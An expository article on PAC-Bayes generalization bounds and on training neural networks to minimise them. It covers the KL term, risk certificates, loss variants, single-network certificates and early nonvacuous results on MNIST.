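# Training neural networks on PAC-Bayes bounds: risk certificates and the KL term in large networks

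## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and what is self-bounding learning?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a randomised model's error on new data, calculated from the training data alone. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the data. "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over models, one from before training and one from after it. The bound is roughly the model's training error plus a penalty that grows as the second distribution moves away from the first.

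David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. A neural network can be trained with such a bound as its loss. Gradient descent then looks for the distribution over weights with the smallest guaranteed error, so training produces both a network and a guarantee. In larger networks, the KL penalty in the bound tends either to make the guarantee useless or to keep the weights near their starting point, and much of the research on this method is about avoiding these problems.

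### Risk, empirical risk and the cost of choosing

Suppose a learner has n examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1. The simplest gives 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is an error rate. The risk R(w) of a network with weights w is its expected loss on a new example from that distribution, and its empirical risk r(w) is its average loss on the n examples. The learner wants R(w) to be small but can compute only r(w).

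If the weights w are fixed before anyone looks at the data, the empirical risk r(w) is usually close to the true risk R(w). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, R(w) exceeds r(w) by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. This guarantee doesn't cover trained weights, because training selects them for their low empirical risk. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains the standard solution, the union bound. With M candidate networks, it adds up their M failure probabilities, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(M/δ). The extra ln M accounts for using the data to choose among the M candidates. With real-valued weights, M is infinite, so this bound is no longer useful. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the union bound by replacing ln M with a different quantity.

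### Prior, posterior and the KL term

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a stochastic predictor, which draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for every prediction, rather than to one network with fixed weights. Statisticians often call this predictor a Gibbs classifier, as *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) does. Its risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over weights w drawn from Q.

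The posterior, Q, is the distribution over weights that training outputs. The prior, P, is a distribution over weights that the learner fixes without using the examples on which it will evaluate the bound. The KL term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, KL(Q||P), which is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P puts none.

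If the prior P is uniform over M candidates and the posterior Q puts all its probability on one of them, the KL term is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound. If P is spread smoothly over real-valued weights and Q puts all its probability on a single weight vector, the KL term is infinite. So a PAC-Bayes guarantee for a neural network with a smooth prior needs a posterior with some spread, which is why the predictor has to be stochastic.

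### The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem

Many PAC-Bayes bounds exist. The one from which several others follow is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001 and which Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, sharpened to its present form. Take any prior P, any δ between 0 and 1, and n of at least 8. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

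kl(r(Q) || R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The lower-case kl on the left is the binary KL divergence, which compares two Bernoulli distributions with means q and p: kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The learner can compute everything in the inequality except R(Q), so the risk certificate is the largest value of R(Q) that the inequality permits.

As an invented but realistic example, suppose n is 60,000, δ is 0.05 and the empirical risk is 2%. The logarithm on the right is about 9 nats, which is negligible once divided by 60,000, so the certificate depends almost entirely on KL/n. With a KL term of 500 nats the certificate is 4.4%, with 5,000 nats it is about 13%, and with 36,000 nats it reaches 50%. For a two-class problem, a 50% certificate is vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, which requires no training. Some authors reserve the word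 for bounds above 100%, as Džiugaitė (2019) does in *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*.

A looser version is easier to read. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the theorem into a bound of the type McAllester first proved:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

In this version, the bound is explicitly the training error plus a penalty, but it is looser when errors are small. In the example with 5,000 nats, it gives about 22% instead of 13%.

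The probability in the theorem is only over the draw of the sample. If we repeatedly collected n examples with the prior fixed, some posterior would violate the inequality in at most a fraction δ of these samples. For the one sample that the learner actually has, the certificate is either right or wrong. Higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly because δ appears only inside a logarithm, so lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds about 6 nats. The assumption of independent draws matters much more. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls it the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and a certificate does not apply to data from another distribution.

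The theorem requires that the prior P not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, and much of the work built on the theorem relies on this condition. Džiugaitė gives the order of events. The data distribution is fixed first, then the learner chooses P, then the sample is drawn, and from then on the inequality holds. P may depend on the data distribution, but the learner has access to that distribution only through the sample. A learner can still train the prior on some examples and evaluate the bound on the rest.

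The second is that the inequality holds for all posteriors at once. The learner can therefore use the data to compare a million candidates for Q and keep the one with the best certificate, and that certificate is as valid as if the learner had tried only one. This is why the bound can be minimised by gradient descent and still hold for the result.

### How this differs from Bayesian inference

"Prior" and "posterior" mean something different in PAC-Bayes than in Bayesian statistics, where the prior expresses beliefs and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the data to give the posterior. A PAC-Bayes prior is only a reference point, and the posterior may be any distribution. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) therefore concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the "true" one, because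 there is none. The certificate is valid even if the prior is badly chosen, though a bad prior produces a large KL term and so a weak certificate.

PAC-Bayes bounds are still connected to Bayesian inference. Alquier uses a simpler bound whose penalty is KL(Q||P)/λ for a fixed λ, and shows that the posterior minimizing it is proportional to P(w) times exp(−λ r(w)). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ equals n, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. For other losses, such as the error rate, the formula differs from Bayes' rule.

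### Where the KL term comes from

Maurer's proof is short. With its steps slightly reordered, it runs like this:

1. Fix one weight vector w and consider exp(n · kl(r(w)||R(w))), a number that becomes enormous when the empirical risk of w strays far from its risk. Maurer shows that the average of this number over all possible samples is at most 2√n, whatever R(w) is.
2. This is true of every w, so it is also true on average over w from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, one may swap the two averages. Let A be the average over P for the sample in hand. Then the mean of A over samples is at most 2√n.
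3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, A is at most 2√n/δ.
4. Now change from P to Q. For any function f of the weights, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. (This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula.) With f = n · kl(r(w)||R(w)), the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ).
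5. The binary kl is convex, so kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) is no larger than the average of kl(r(w)||R(w)) under Q. Divide by n.

Step 4 introduces the KL term by replacing an average over the prior with an average over the posterior. Only step 3 can fail by chance, and A does not involve Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously with no further correction. Step 2 requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He also shows that the average in step 1 is at least √n when the loss is 0 or 1, so removing the √n entirely, if possible, would take a quite different proof.

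### Self-bounding learning

The idea of getting a model and a guarantee from the same data predates its use in deep learning. Freund (1998), in *Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, defined a self-bounding algorithm as one that outputs both a hypothesis and a reliable upper bound on that hypothesis's error. He called such an algorithm sound if, for any data distribution and any sample size, the stated bound is too low with probability at most δ over the draw of the training set.

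Freund wrote that classical bounds, which hold for every distribution and are fixed before any data arrive, were almost always much too pessimistic. For example, the decision-tree learner C4.5 grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the split that looks best, and a classical bound counts every tree of a given size. But if one split beats the others by a wide margin at each step, another training set would almost certainly have led to the same tree, so the bound should count only that one. Freund's general algorithm makes this rigorous by tracing all the ways the learner might have run if its statistics had come out a little differently. This can take exponentially longer than the learning itself, so he also gave a faster but looser version for learners that improve a hypothesis by small local changes.

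Langford and Blum (2003), in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, found a simpler bookkeeping. Their learner makes a sequence of choices, each from a finite set that depends on the choices before it. Start with the whole allowance of failure probability δ at the first choice, split it equally among the options, and keep splitting at each later choice. A hypothesis that the learner reaches through choice sets of sizes |C₁|, |C₂| and so on ends up with δ divided by the product of those sizes. Its risk then exceeds its empirical risk by at most

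√((ln(1/δ) + ln|C₁| + ln|C₂| + …) / (2n))

The learner can add up these logarithms as it goes. Langford and Blum give the example of learning an OR over N yes/no features by picking useful features one at a time. If the learner stops after k features, the sum is at most k ln(N + 1), whereas a bound that counts every possible OR uses N ln 2 instead. For 10 features out of 1,000, the sum is at most about 69 nats, compared with 693. The advantage disappears when the learner needs most of the features.

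In PAC-Bayes terms, the shares of δ are a prior, fixed before any data arrive, and the sum of logarithms is the KL term for a posterior that puts all its probability on a single hypothesis. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this method to real-valued weights. A learner that minimises such a bound and reports its value is self-bounding in Freund's sense. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use "self-certified" for the more demanding case in which all the data are used both to train the predictor and to compute its certificate, and the certificate is reasonably tight.

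### Why not just hold out a test set?

A model is usually evaluated by counting its mistakes on examples kept out of training. Langford uses this count to bound the model's true error rate. If the model makes k mistakes on m fresh examples, the bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would still occur with probability at least δ. He describes this bound as essentially perfectly tight. For 200 mistakes on 10,000 fresh examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.25%. The guarantee requires the learner to fix the model before seeing the test examples, so it no longer holds if the learner uses them to choose among models.

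The test set bound is hard to beat. In a slightly loosened form it is kl(k/m || R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, which is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality without the KL term and the 2√n. It also covers an ordinary network with fixed weights, while the PAC-Bayes theorem covers only the stochastic predictor.

Holding out a test set leaves less data for training. Langford points out that for some natural learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have cut the true error from 50% to zero. That is an extreme case, and the loss is small when data is plentiful. On decision trees, he compared a test set bound using an 80/20 split with a microchoice-style bound using all the data for training. The training bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar pattern for neural networks on four data sets. PAC-Bayes certificates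 were generally competitive with test set bounds, and were clearly tighter once the experimenters had removed at least 75% of the training data.

Unlike a test set, a training bound can also guide training and model selection without a validation set, because it stays valid however the learner searches.

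## How is a bound turned into a training loss and a certificate?

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds the risk R(Q) only implicitly, because R(Q) sits inside the binary kl and can't be isolated algebraically. A computer can search for the largest R(Q) that the theorem allows, but gradient descent also needs to know how that value changes with the weights. So most methods train on a simpler, slightly looser formula, then use the theorem itself to compute the certificate. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) gave this family of methods its name ("backprop" is backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network).

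### Three losses from one theorem

Write K for the right-hand side of the theorem:

K = (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The theorem is then kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ K. Replacing the binary kl with a lower bound that is easy to solve for R(Q) gives an explicit upper bound on R(Q), and different lower bounds give different training losses.

Pinsker's inequality gives the McAllester-type bound from the previous section, which as a training loss has the name "classic":

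f_classic = r(Q) + √(K/2)

Džiugaitė and Daniel Roy trained networks on essentially this loss in 2017. Its weakness is that Pinsker's inequality looks only at the gap between r and R. A true error rate of 4% is much less likely to produce a training error of 1% by chance than a true rate of 51% is to produce 48%, but Pinsker's inequality treats the two gaps alike. A refined version takes this into account:

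kl(r||R) ≥ (R − r)² / (2R), for r < R

This is stronger than Pinsker's 2(R − r)² exactly when R is below 1/4, which is where a useful classifier should be. Putting it into the theorem gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(2 R(Q) K)

with R(Q) on both sides. Rivasplata and colleagues noticed that this is a quadratic inequality in √R(Q). Solving it and squaring the result gives the quadratic loss:

f_quad = (√(r(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))²

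Thiemann and colleagues had already dealt with the same inequality differently, in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016). For any λ > 0, √(2RK) is at most λR/2 + K/λ. Substituting this and collecting the terms in R(Q) gives the λ loss, which is valid for all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

f_λ = r(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2))

Because the bound holds for every λ simultaneously, the learner can tune λ on the data without weakening the guarantee. The best λ is 2/(1 + √(1 + 2r(Q)/K)), which makes the λ bound equal to the quadratic bound. The λ loss is therefore no tighter, but it has the advantage that for a fixed λ it is a weighted sum of the training error and the KL term.

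If Q can be any distribution, that sum has an exact minimiser, the exponential posterior from the previous section with λn in place of λ. Yevgeny Seldin's textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), therefore recommends alternating between computing the best Q for the current λ and the best λ for that Q. Each step lowers the bound. The bound is convex in Q and in λ separately but not in both together, so the alternation could stop at a poor solution. Thiemann and colleagues gave a condition under which it reaches the global minimum.

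That condition doesn't help much with a neural network, where Q is a Gaussian and r(Q) is not a convex function of the Gaussian's parameters. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues keep the alternation but use gradient steps for both parts, starting from λ = 1. Outside classification, the method in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) also trains on a λ-type objective and then evaluates the original bound at the resulting posterior.

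### Differentiating the exact bound

It turns out that the simpler formulas aren't strictly necessary. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, train on the theorem itself. Let p be the empirical risk r(Q) and let q be the certificate, meaning the solution above p of kl(p||q) = K. There is no formula for q, but if p and K change slightly, q must change by just enough to keep the two sides equal. Implicit differentiation turns this into a gradient with respect to the parameters of Q:

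∇q = ξ · ( [ln((1−p)/(1−q)) − ln(p/q)] ∇p + ∇K )

ξ = 1 / ( (1−p)/(1−q) − p/q )

At each training step the program computes p and K, finds q numerically, and substitutes all three into this expression. In 2009, Pascal Germain and colleagues used a special case of it to train linear classifiers with a Gaussian posterior. García-Pérez and colleagues generalise their equation and note that later work seems to have overlooked it.

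They also derive two new closed-form bounds. The first, r + K + √(2rK), is always tighter than the quadratic bound. The second replaces K with K(1 − r) in the quadratic bound, which matters mainly when the training error is large.

The table shows how much the choice of bound matters when n = 30,000, δ = 0.025, the training error is 2% and the KL term is 300 nats. The logarithm adds 9.5 nats, so K = 309.5/30,000 = 0.0103. The last column uses each bound's gradient to calculate how many training mistakes the learner must remove to offset one extra nat of KL.

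| Bound | Limit on the risk | Training mistakes worth one nat |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 9.2% | 3.5 |
| λ, with λ = 1 | 6.1% | 1.0 |
| λ, with the best λ (0.62) | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| Quadratic | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| r + K + √(2rK) | 5.1% | 1.3 |
| Inverted binary kl | 4.7% | 1.1 |

During training with the classic loss, the network moves away from the prior only if each extra nat of KL reduces the number of mistakes by 3.5, whereas the theorem requires a reduction of only 1.1 (last column). The classic loss therefore keeps the weights closer to their starting point than the guarantee requires, which is one reason why people who train on a looser loss often reduce its KL term by hand. García-Pérez and colleagues argue more generally that, for a training loss, the direction of the gradient matters more than how close the value is to the bound.

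The ranking depends on the error rate. With the same K but a training error of 30%, the classic bound gives 37.2%, the quadratic bound 39.0% and the inverted kl 36.8%. When the network makes many mistakes, the classic bound is nearly as tight as the inverted kl, and the quadratic bound is looser.

### The training algorithm

To run any of this, one needs a family of distributions over weights that is easy to sample from and has a simple KL term. The standard choice is a factorised Gaussian. Each weight has its own mean μ and its own standard deviation σ, independent of all the others, so the network has twice as many parameters to train as usual. To keep σ positive, the program stores a number ρ and sets σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)). The algorithm of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then goes like this:

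1. Set every μ and ρ to the prior's values. The KL term starts at zero.
2. Draw a standard Gaussian number V for each weight, and form the weight W = μ + σV.
3. Run a batch of examples through the network with weights W. Combine the average loss with the KL term using one of the formulas above.
4. Backpropagate. The gradient for μ is the ordinary gradient at W plus the gradient of the KL part. For ρ, multiply the ordinary gradient by V/(1 + exp(−ρ)) and again add the KL part.
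5. Update μ and ρ, and go back to step 2.

The method depends on step 2, where the randomness comes from V, whose distribution never changes. W is therefore a differentiable function of μ and σ, and the gradient averaged over V equals the gradient of the average loss. Charles Blundell and colleagues used the same trick in 2015 for Bayes by Backprop, a method for approximate Bayesian inference. The trick takes at most about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

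In Rivasplata and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the KL term rose quickly from zero and began to fall later in training. Noisy gradients, a bad learning rate or stopping early can all produce a poor posterior, but they can't invalidate the certificate, because the theorem holds for every posterior.

Gradient descent cannot minimize the error rate directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a prediction, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, but the theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value, which caps the loss at ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, and divide the loss by 11.5.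 Minimum probabilities above 0.01 distorted the loss and made training worse, while Rivasplata and colleagues found that much lower ones made no visible difference.

The rescaling also makes training weigh mistakes against the KL term differently than the bound on the error rate does. An input whose correct label gets a probability of one half, and so is on the edge of being misclassified, contributes only ln 2/11.5 ≈ 0.06 to the loss. The error rate can therefore be up to about 17 times the rescaled loss. To correct for this, García-Pérez and colleagues used their observation that the error rate rose roughly in proportion to the cross-entropy during training. They estimate the ratio of error rate to cross-entropy from running averages and multiply the cross-entropy gradient by it. On MNIST this lowered their certificate on the error rate from 35.6% to 32.5%, with a prior chosen without using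 any data.

**The KL term.** For one weight with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the KL term is

½ [ ln(σ₀²/σ²) + (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 ]

Because the weights are independent, the network's KL term is the sum of the KL terms of the individual weights. In each of these, the middle term penalizes moving the mean, measured in units of the prior's standard deviation, and the other terms penalize changing the spread. If every σ stays at σ₀, the total is the squared distance between the prior and posterior mean vectors divided by 2σ₀². With σ₀ = 0.03, a KL of 300 nats then corresponds to moving the mean vector a distance of about 0.73. Halving the spread of a single weight from σ₀ adds 0.32 nats, even if its mean doesn't move.

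The formula makes the choice of σ₀ important. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven values from 0.1 to 0.005. Large values made training unstable, and small ones allowed little exploration of the weight space. The simplest choice for the centre μ₀ is the network's random initial weights. This makes the prior random, but Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the theorem only requires the randomness to be independent of the data.

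### From the trained posterior to a certificate

The final training loss is already an upper bound on the rescaled cross-entropy, but users want a bound on the error rate. Because of the factor of 17, a 1% bound on the rescaled cross-entropy would only guarantee an error rate of at most 17%. After training, the learner therefore applies the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem directly to the error rate, which is valid because the theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

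One obstacle remains. The empirical risk r(Q) is an average over all possible weights drawn from Q, and nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network. John Langford and Rich Caruana proposed the remedy in 2001, and it is still the standard one. Draw m weight vectors from Q, compute the training error of each, and call the average r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over these draws,

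kl(r̂ || r(Q)) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m

Inverting the binary kl gives an upper limit on r(Q). The certificate never decreases as r(Q) increases, so this limit can replace r(Q) in the theorem. Inverting the binary kl a second time then gives the final certificate, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over the draws of the data and the weights.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use m = 150,000 weight samples, δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, so their certificates hold with probability 96.5%. Suppose that the 2% in the worked example is an average over that many samples. The inner inversion raises it to 2.12%, and the outer one then gives 4.9% instead of 4.7%. With only 1,000 samples, the inner limit would be 3.8% and the certificate 7.2%. The large m therefore makes the certificate much tighter, but evaluating 150,000 networks on 30,000 examples takes 4.5 billion predictions. This is done only once, after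 training.

The learner will usually have trained many versions with different settings and want to report the best certificate. Settings that affect only the search for Q, such as the learning rate, need no correction. Settings that change the prior, such as σ₀, do need one, because the theorem holds for one prior at a time. A union bound over C combinations of these settings adds ln C nats to the KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that this is a small addition. Even 42 million combinations would add under 18 nats, which in the example raises the certificate from 4.7% to 4.8%. They also found that, over more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, settings with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, which supports using the certificate to choose settings.

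The certificate covers only the stochastic predictor, on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. It bounds the error averaged over weight draws and inputs, so the error can be higher for a particular draw and much higher on a rare class. It doesn't cover the network that always uses the posterior's mean weights, or the ensemble in which many networks sampled from the posterior vote. Most users would prefer to deploy one of these two, which in practice often make fewer test errors because the added noise somewhat reduces the stochastic predictor's accuracy.

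### Certificates for a single network

To get a guarantee for one fixed network, one can either draw a single network from the posterior and keep it or choose a particular network, such as the one with the mean weights.

Bounds for a single drawn network have the name "disintegrated", and go back to work by Olivier Catoni and by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret in 2007. One version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data and of one weight vector w from Q,

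kl(r(w)||R(w)) ≤ ( ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The KL term averages this log-ratio over Q, but this bound uses only its value for the network actually drawn. The proof is shorter than the one for the stochastic predictor. When exp(n · kl(r(w)||R(w))) is multiplied by P(w)/Q(w) and averaged over w from Q, the result is at most the average of the exponential over w from P. By Maurer's result, the mean of this last average over samples is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality to the data and the weights together and then taking logarithms gives the bound.

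The bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once, only for the one posterior that a procedure chosen in advance produces from the data. Training by gradient descent is allowed because it is such a procedure. If the learner draws twenty networks from Q and keeps the one with the best certificate, the complexity term needs another ln 20 nats for that certificate to be valid.

For Gaussians with equal spread, ln(Q(w)/P(w)) varies around the KL term with a standard deviation of √(2·KL), which is about 24 nats when the KL term is 300. In the worked example, a draw with a log ratio one standard deviation above the KL term and a training error of 2% gets a certificate of 4.8%, almost the same as the stochastic predictor's. The certificate also takes less computation, because measuring one network's training error requires a single pass over the data and no Monte Carlo step.

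Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* that training on this bound is unstable because the sampled log-ratio has high variance. By a rough calculation, the noise it adds to the gradient grows with the square root of the number of weights, whereas the useful part grows with the square root of the KL term. A network may have half a million weights and a KL term of a few hundred nats, so the noise can be much larger than the useful part. They replace the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence, a measure related to the KL divergence that doesn't depend on the particular draw. For Gaussians with equal spread, this divergence is twice the KL term, and the logarithm in the bound is also slightly larger. Together, these changes raise the certificate in the worked example to 6.2%.

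Their bound is looser in theory but easier to train on. In one experiment, with a prior trained on separate examples, training on it gave a certificate of about 1.1%, compared with 25% for the log-ratio version at the same settings. With a much smaller learning rate, the log-ratio version gave 1.9%, which suggests that the optimisation, not the guarantee, caused its earlier poor result.

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues build a self-bounding algorithm on the log-ratio version in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2026, first released in October 2025). Training works much as above, but the spread stays fixed and the loss contains the log-ratio of the network sampled at each step. After training, the algorithm draws one network and returns it with its certificate.

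They are mainly interested in data where some groups are rare. They bound a weighted average of the group risks instead of the average risk, using the weights that give the highest risk within set limits, so that a network can't get a good certificate while performing poorly on a small class. A parameter α controls how far the weights may shift towards the worst groups, and a smaller α gives a looser certificate. Working with one network has a further benefit here, because one can compute its worst-case training risk exactly, whereas the stochastic predictor's is hard even to estimate.

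For some uses a randomly drawn network is still not good enough, and one wants a guarantee for a network of one's own choosing. This is derandomisation proper. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from a simple identity. Choose any fixed classifier h. Let a be the stochastic predictor's error rate on the inputs that h gets right, and b its error rate on the inputs that h gets wrong. Then R(Q) = b·R(h) + a·(1 − R(h)), and so

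R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a)

A PAC-Bayes bound limits R(Q). Lower limits on a and b, with b's limit above a's, then give a guarantee for h. When h is the majority vote of the classifiers in Q, it can only be wrong if at least half of the votes are wrong, so b is at least 1/2, and a is at least 0. This gives the classical result R(h) ≤ 2R(Q). In the worked example, the ensemble of all sampled networks would therefore have a certificate of 9.4%, twice the stochastic predictor's 4.7%, although the ensemble is probably more accurate in practice.

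Leblanc and Germain improve on the factor of two by calculating how close the voting weights can come to an even split. If the weights can't divide evenly, a wrong vote needs clearly more than half the total weight, and b goes up. Their bound was at least as good as the alternatives on all twelve data sets, and often about half as large as the next best.

But the posterior that gives the best bound can be a bad classifier. On MNIST, with a vote over 200 decision trees, the paper's certificate was 23.6% for a classifier with 22.6% test error. The factor-two bound gave a looser certificate, 26.9%, for a classifier with only 8.0% test error. The lower limits also depend on the structure of a vote, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work. A network with the mean weights isn't a vote. It could in principle fail on an input that nearly every sampled network gets right, in which case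 b is close to zero and the identity gives no useful bound.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, address the mean-weight network directly. If the loss were convex in the weights, the network with the mean weights w̄ would never have a higher loss than the average over Q, and the ordinary bound would cover it. Neural networks aren't convex, so they calculate the exact extra cost instead:

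[R(w̄) − R(Q)] − [r(w̄) − r(Q)]

This is the difference between the noise's effect on the loss on new data and its effect on the training loss. Only the second bracket is computable. The bound on the whole expression assumes a smooth loss and a smooth network, and uses measures of how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the network is flat around w̄, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect its outputs, the extra term is small, and it shrinks to zero as n grows.

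Older methods extend the bound to the mean network using the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score beats the runner-up's. They show that the noise rarely changes the outputs by more than the margin, but the margin loss in these bounds has no useful gradient, so training needs a different loss. With the smoothness approach, the loss in the bound can also be the training loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues work this out for linear predictors and networks with one hidden layer, but their general theorem contains an unspecified constant. For a deeper network, drawing one set of weights from the posterior is still the simpler way to get a certificate for a single model.

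## How tight are the certificates when the prior uses no data?

A data-free prior is one that the learner fixes without looking at any examples, usually a Gaussian centred on zero or on the network's random initial weights. All n examples can then be used both to train the posterior and to compute its certificate. However, the KL term then reflects the whole change from random weights to trained ones, which loosens the bound. On MNIST, the resulting certificates are usually two to six times the stochastic predictor's measured error. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they are only somewhat better than guessing.

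### Networks with two hidden units

The idea goes back to 2001, when Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, trained very small networks in the ordinary way and added noise to the weights afterwards. For each weight, they searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that would lower training accuracy by a fixed amount with the other weights fixed. This was five percentage points on one problem and one point on the other. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowers accuracy more, so they then shrank every noise level by a common factor until the total drop matched the chosen amount. A weight that has little effect on accuracy gets a lot of noise, so it adds little to the KL term. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same spread for every weight. They chose that spread after seeing the data and accounted for the choice with a union bound.

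The networks had two hidden units. One training set had 100 synthetic examples, in which only one of the 25 inputs carried any information about the label, and the other had 200 examples from ADULT, a census data set. The best bounds then available for networks with fixed weights were useless at this size, with some near 100 for an error rate that can't exceed 1. The bounds for the stochastic networks were two to three orders of magnitude lower, and below 1. Langford and Caruana admit that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a bound computed with the binary kl can never exceed 1.

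They also asked whether the bound could indicate when to stop training. On both problems, the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, but the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic data and 18,000 on ADULT. They concluded that the bound predicts overfitting only weakly.

### Hundreds of thousands of weights on two-class MNIST

The noise test for single weights stops working in large networks, because changing one weight out of half a million has almost no effect on the training error. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) replaced this test with gradient descent on the bound. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They first trained a fully connected network normally to almost no training error. Starting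 from those weights, they took 200,000 gradient steps on the classic loss, adjusting the mean and spread of every weight and the spread of the prior. A union bound again covers the choice of the prior's spread, and together with the confidence term it adds only about 30 nats.

The prior was centred on the random weights that ordinary training started from. Each certificate in the table holds with probability 96.5%, and KL/n is the KL term divided by 55,000.

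| Hidden layers × units | Weights | KL term (nats) | KL/n | Certificate | Test error, stochastic | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.094 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.109 | 17.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.105 | 17.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.119 | 18.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
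| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.156 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.143 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 3.66 | 135% (vacuous) | 50.3% | 50.8% |

These were the first certificates below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples. Older bounds based on the VC dimension were vacuous. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way, and its best known upper limits for these networks run from 26 million to 187 million, far more than the 55,000 training examples. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the size of the weights, which became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

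The certificates are still loose. The stochastic network with one layer of 600 units misclassifies 2.8% of the training images and 3.4% of the test images, a gap of about half a point, but the certificate only bounds the gap at 13 points. A bound on the error computed from the held-out images would be around 3%.

The KL term grows with the size of the network, but much more slowly than the number of weights. In the networks with two hidden layers, going from 300 to 1,200 units multiplies the number of weights by 7.3 and the KL term by only 1.5, so the KL term per weight falls from 0.018 to 0.0036 nats. Adding depth increases the KL term more than adding width. With 600 units per layer, each additional layer adds about 1,300 to 1,400 nats, and the network with two layers of 300 units has a larger KL term than the one with a single layer of 600, even though it has fewer weights. The certificate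 gets worse as the networks grow, although their test error hardly changes across the table.

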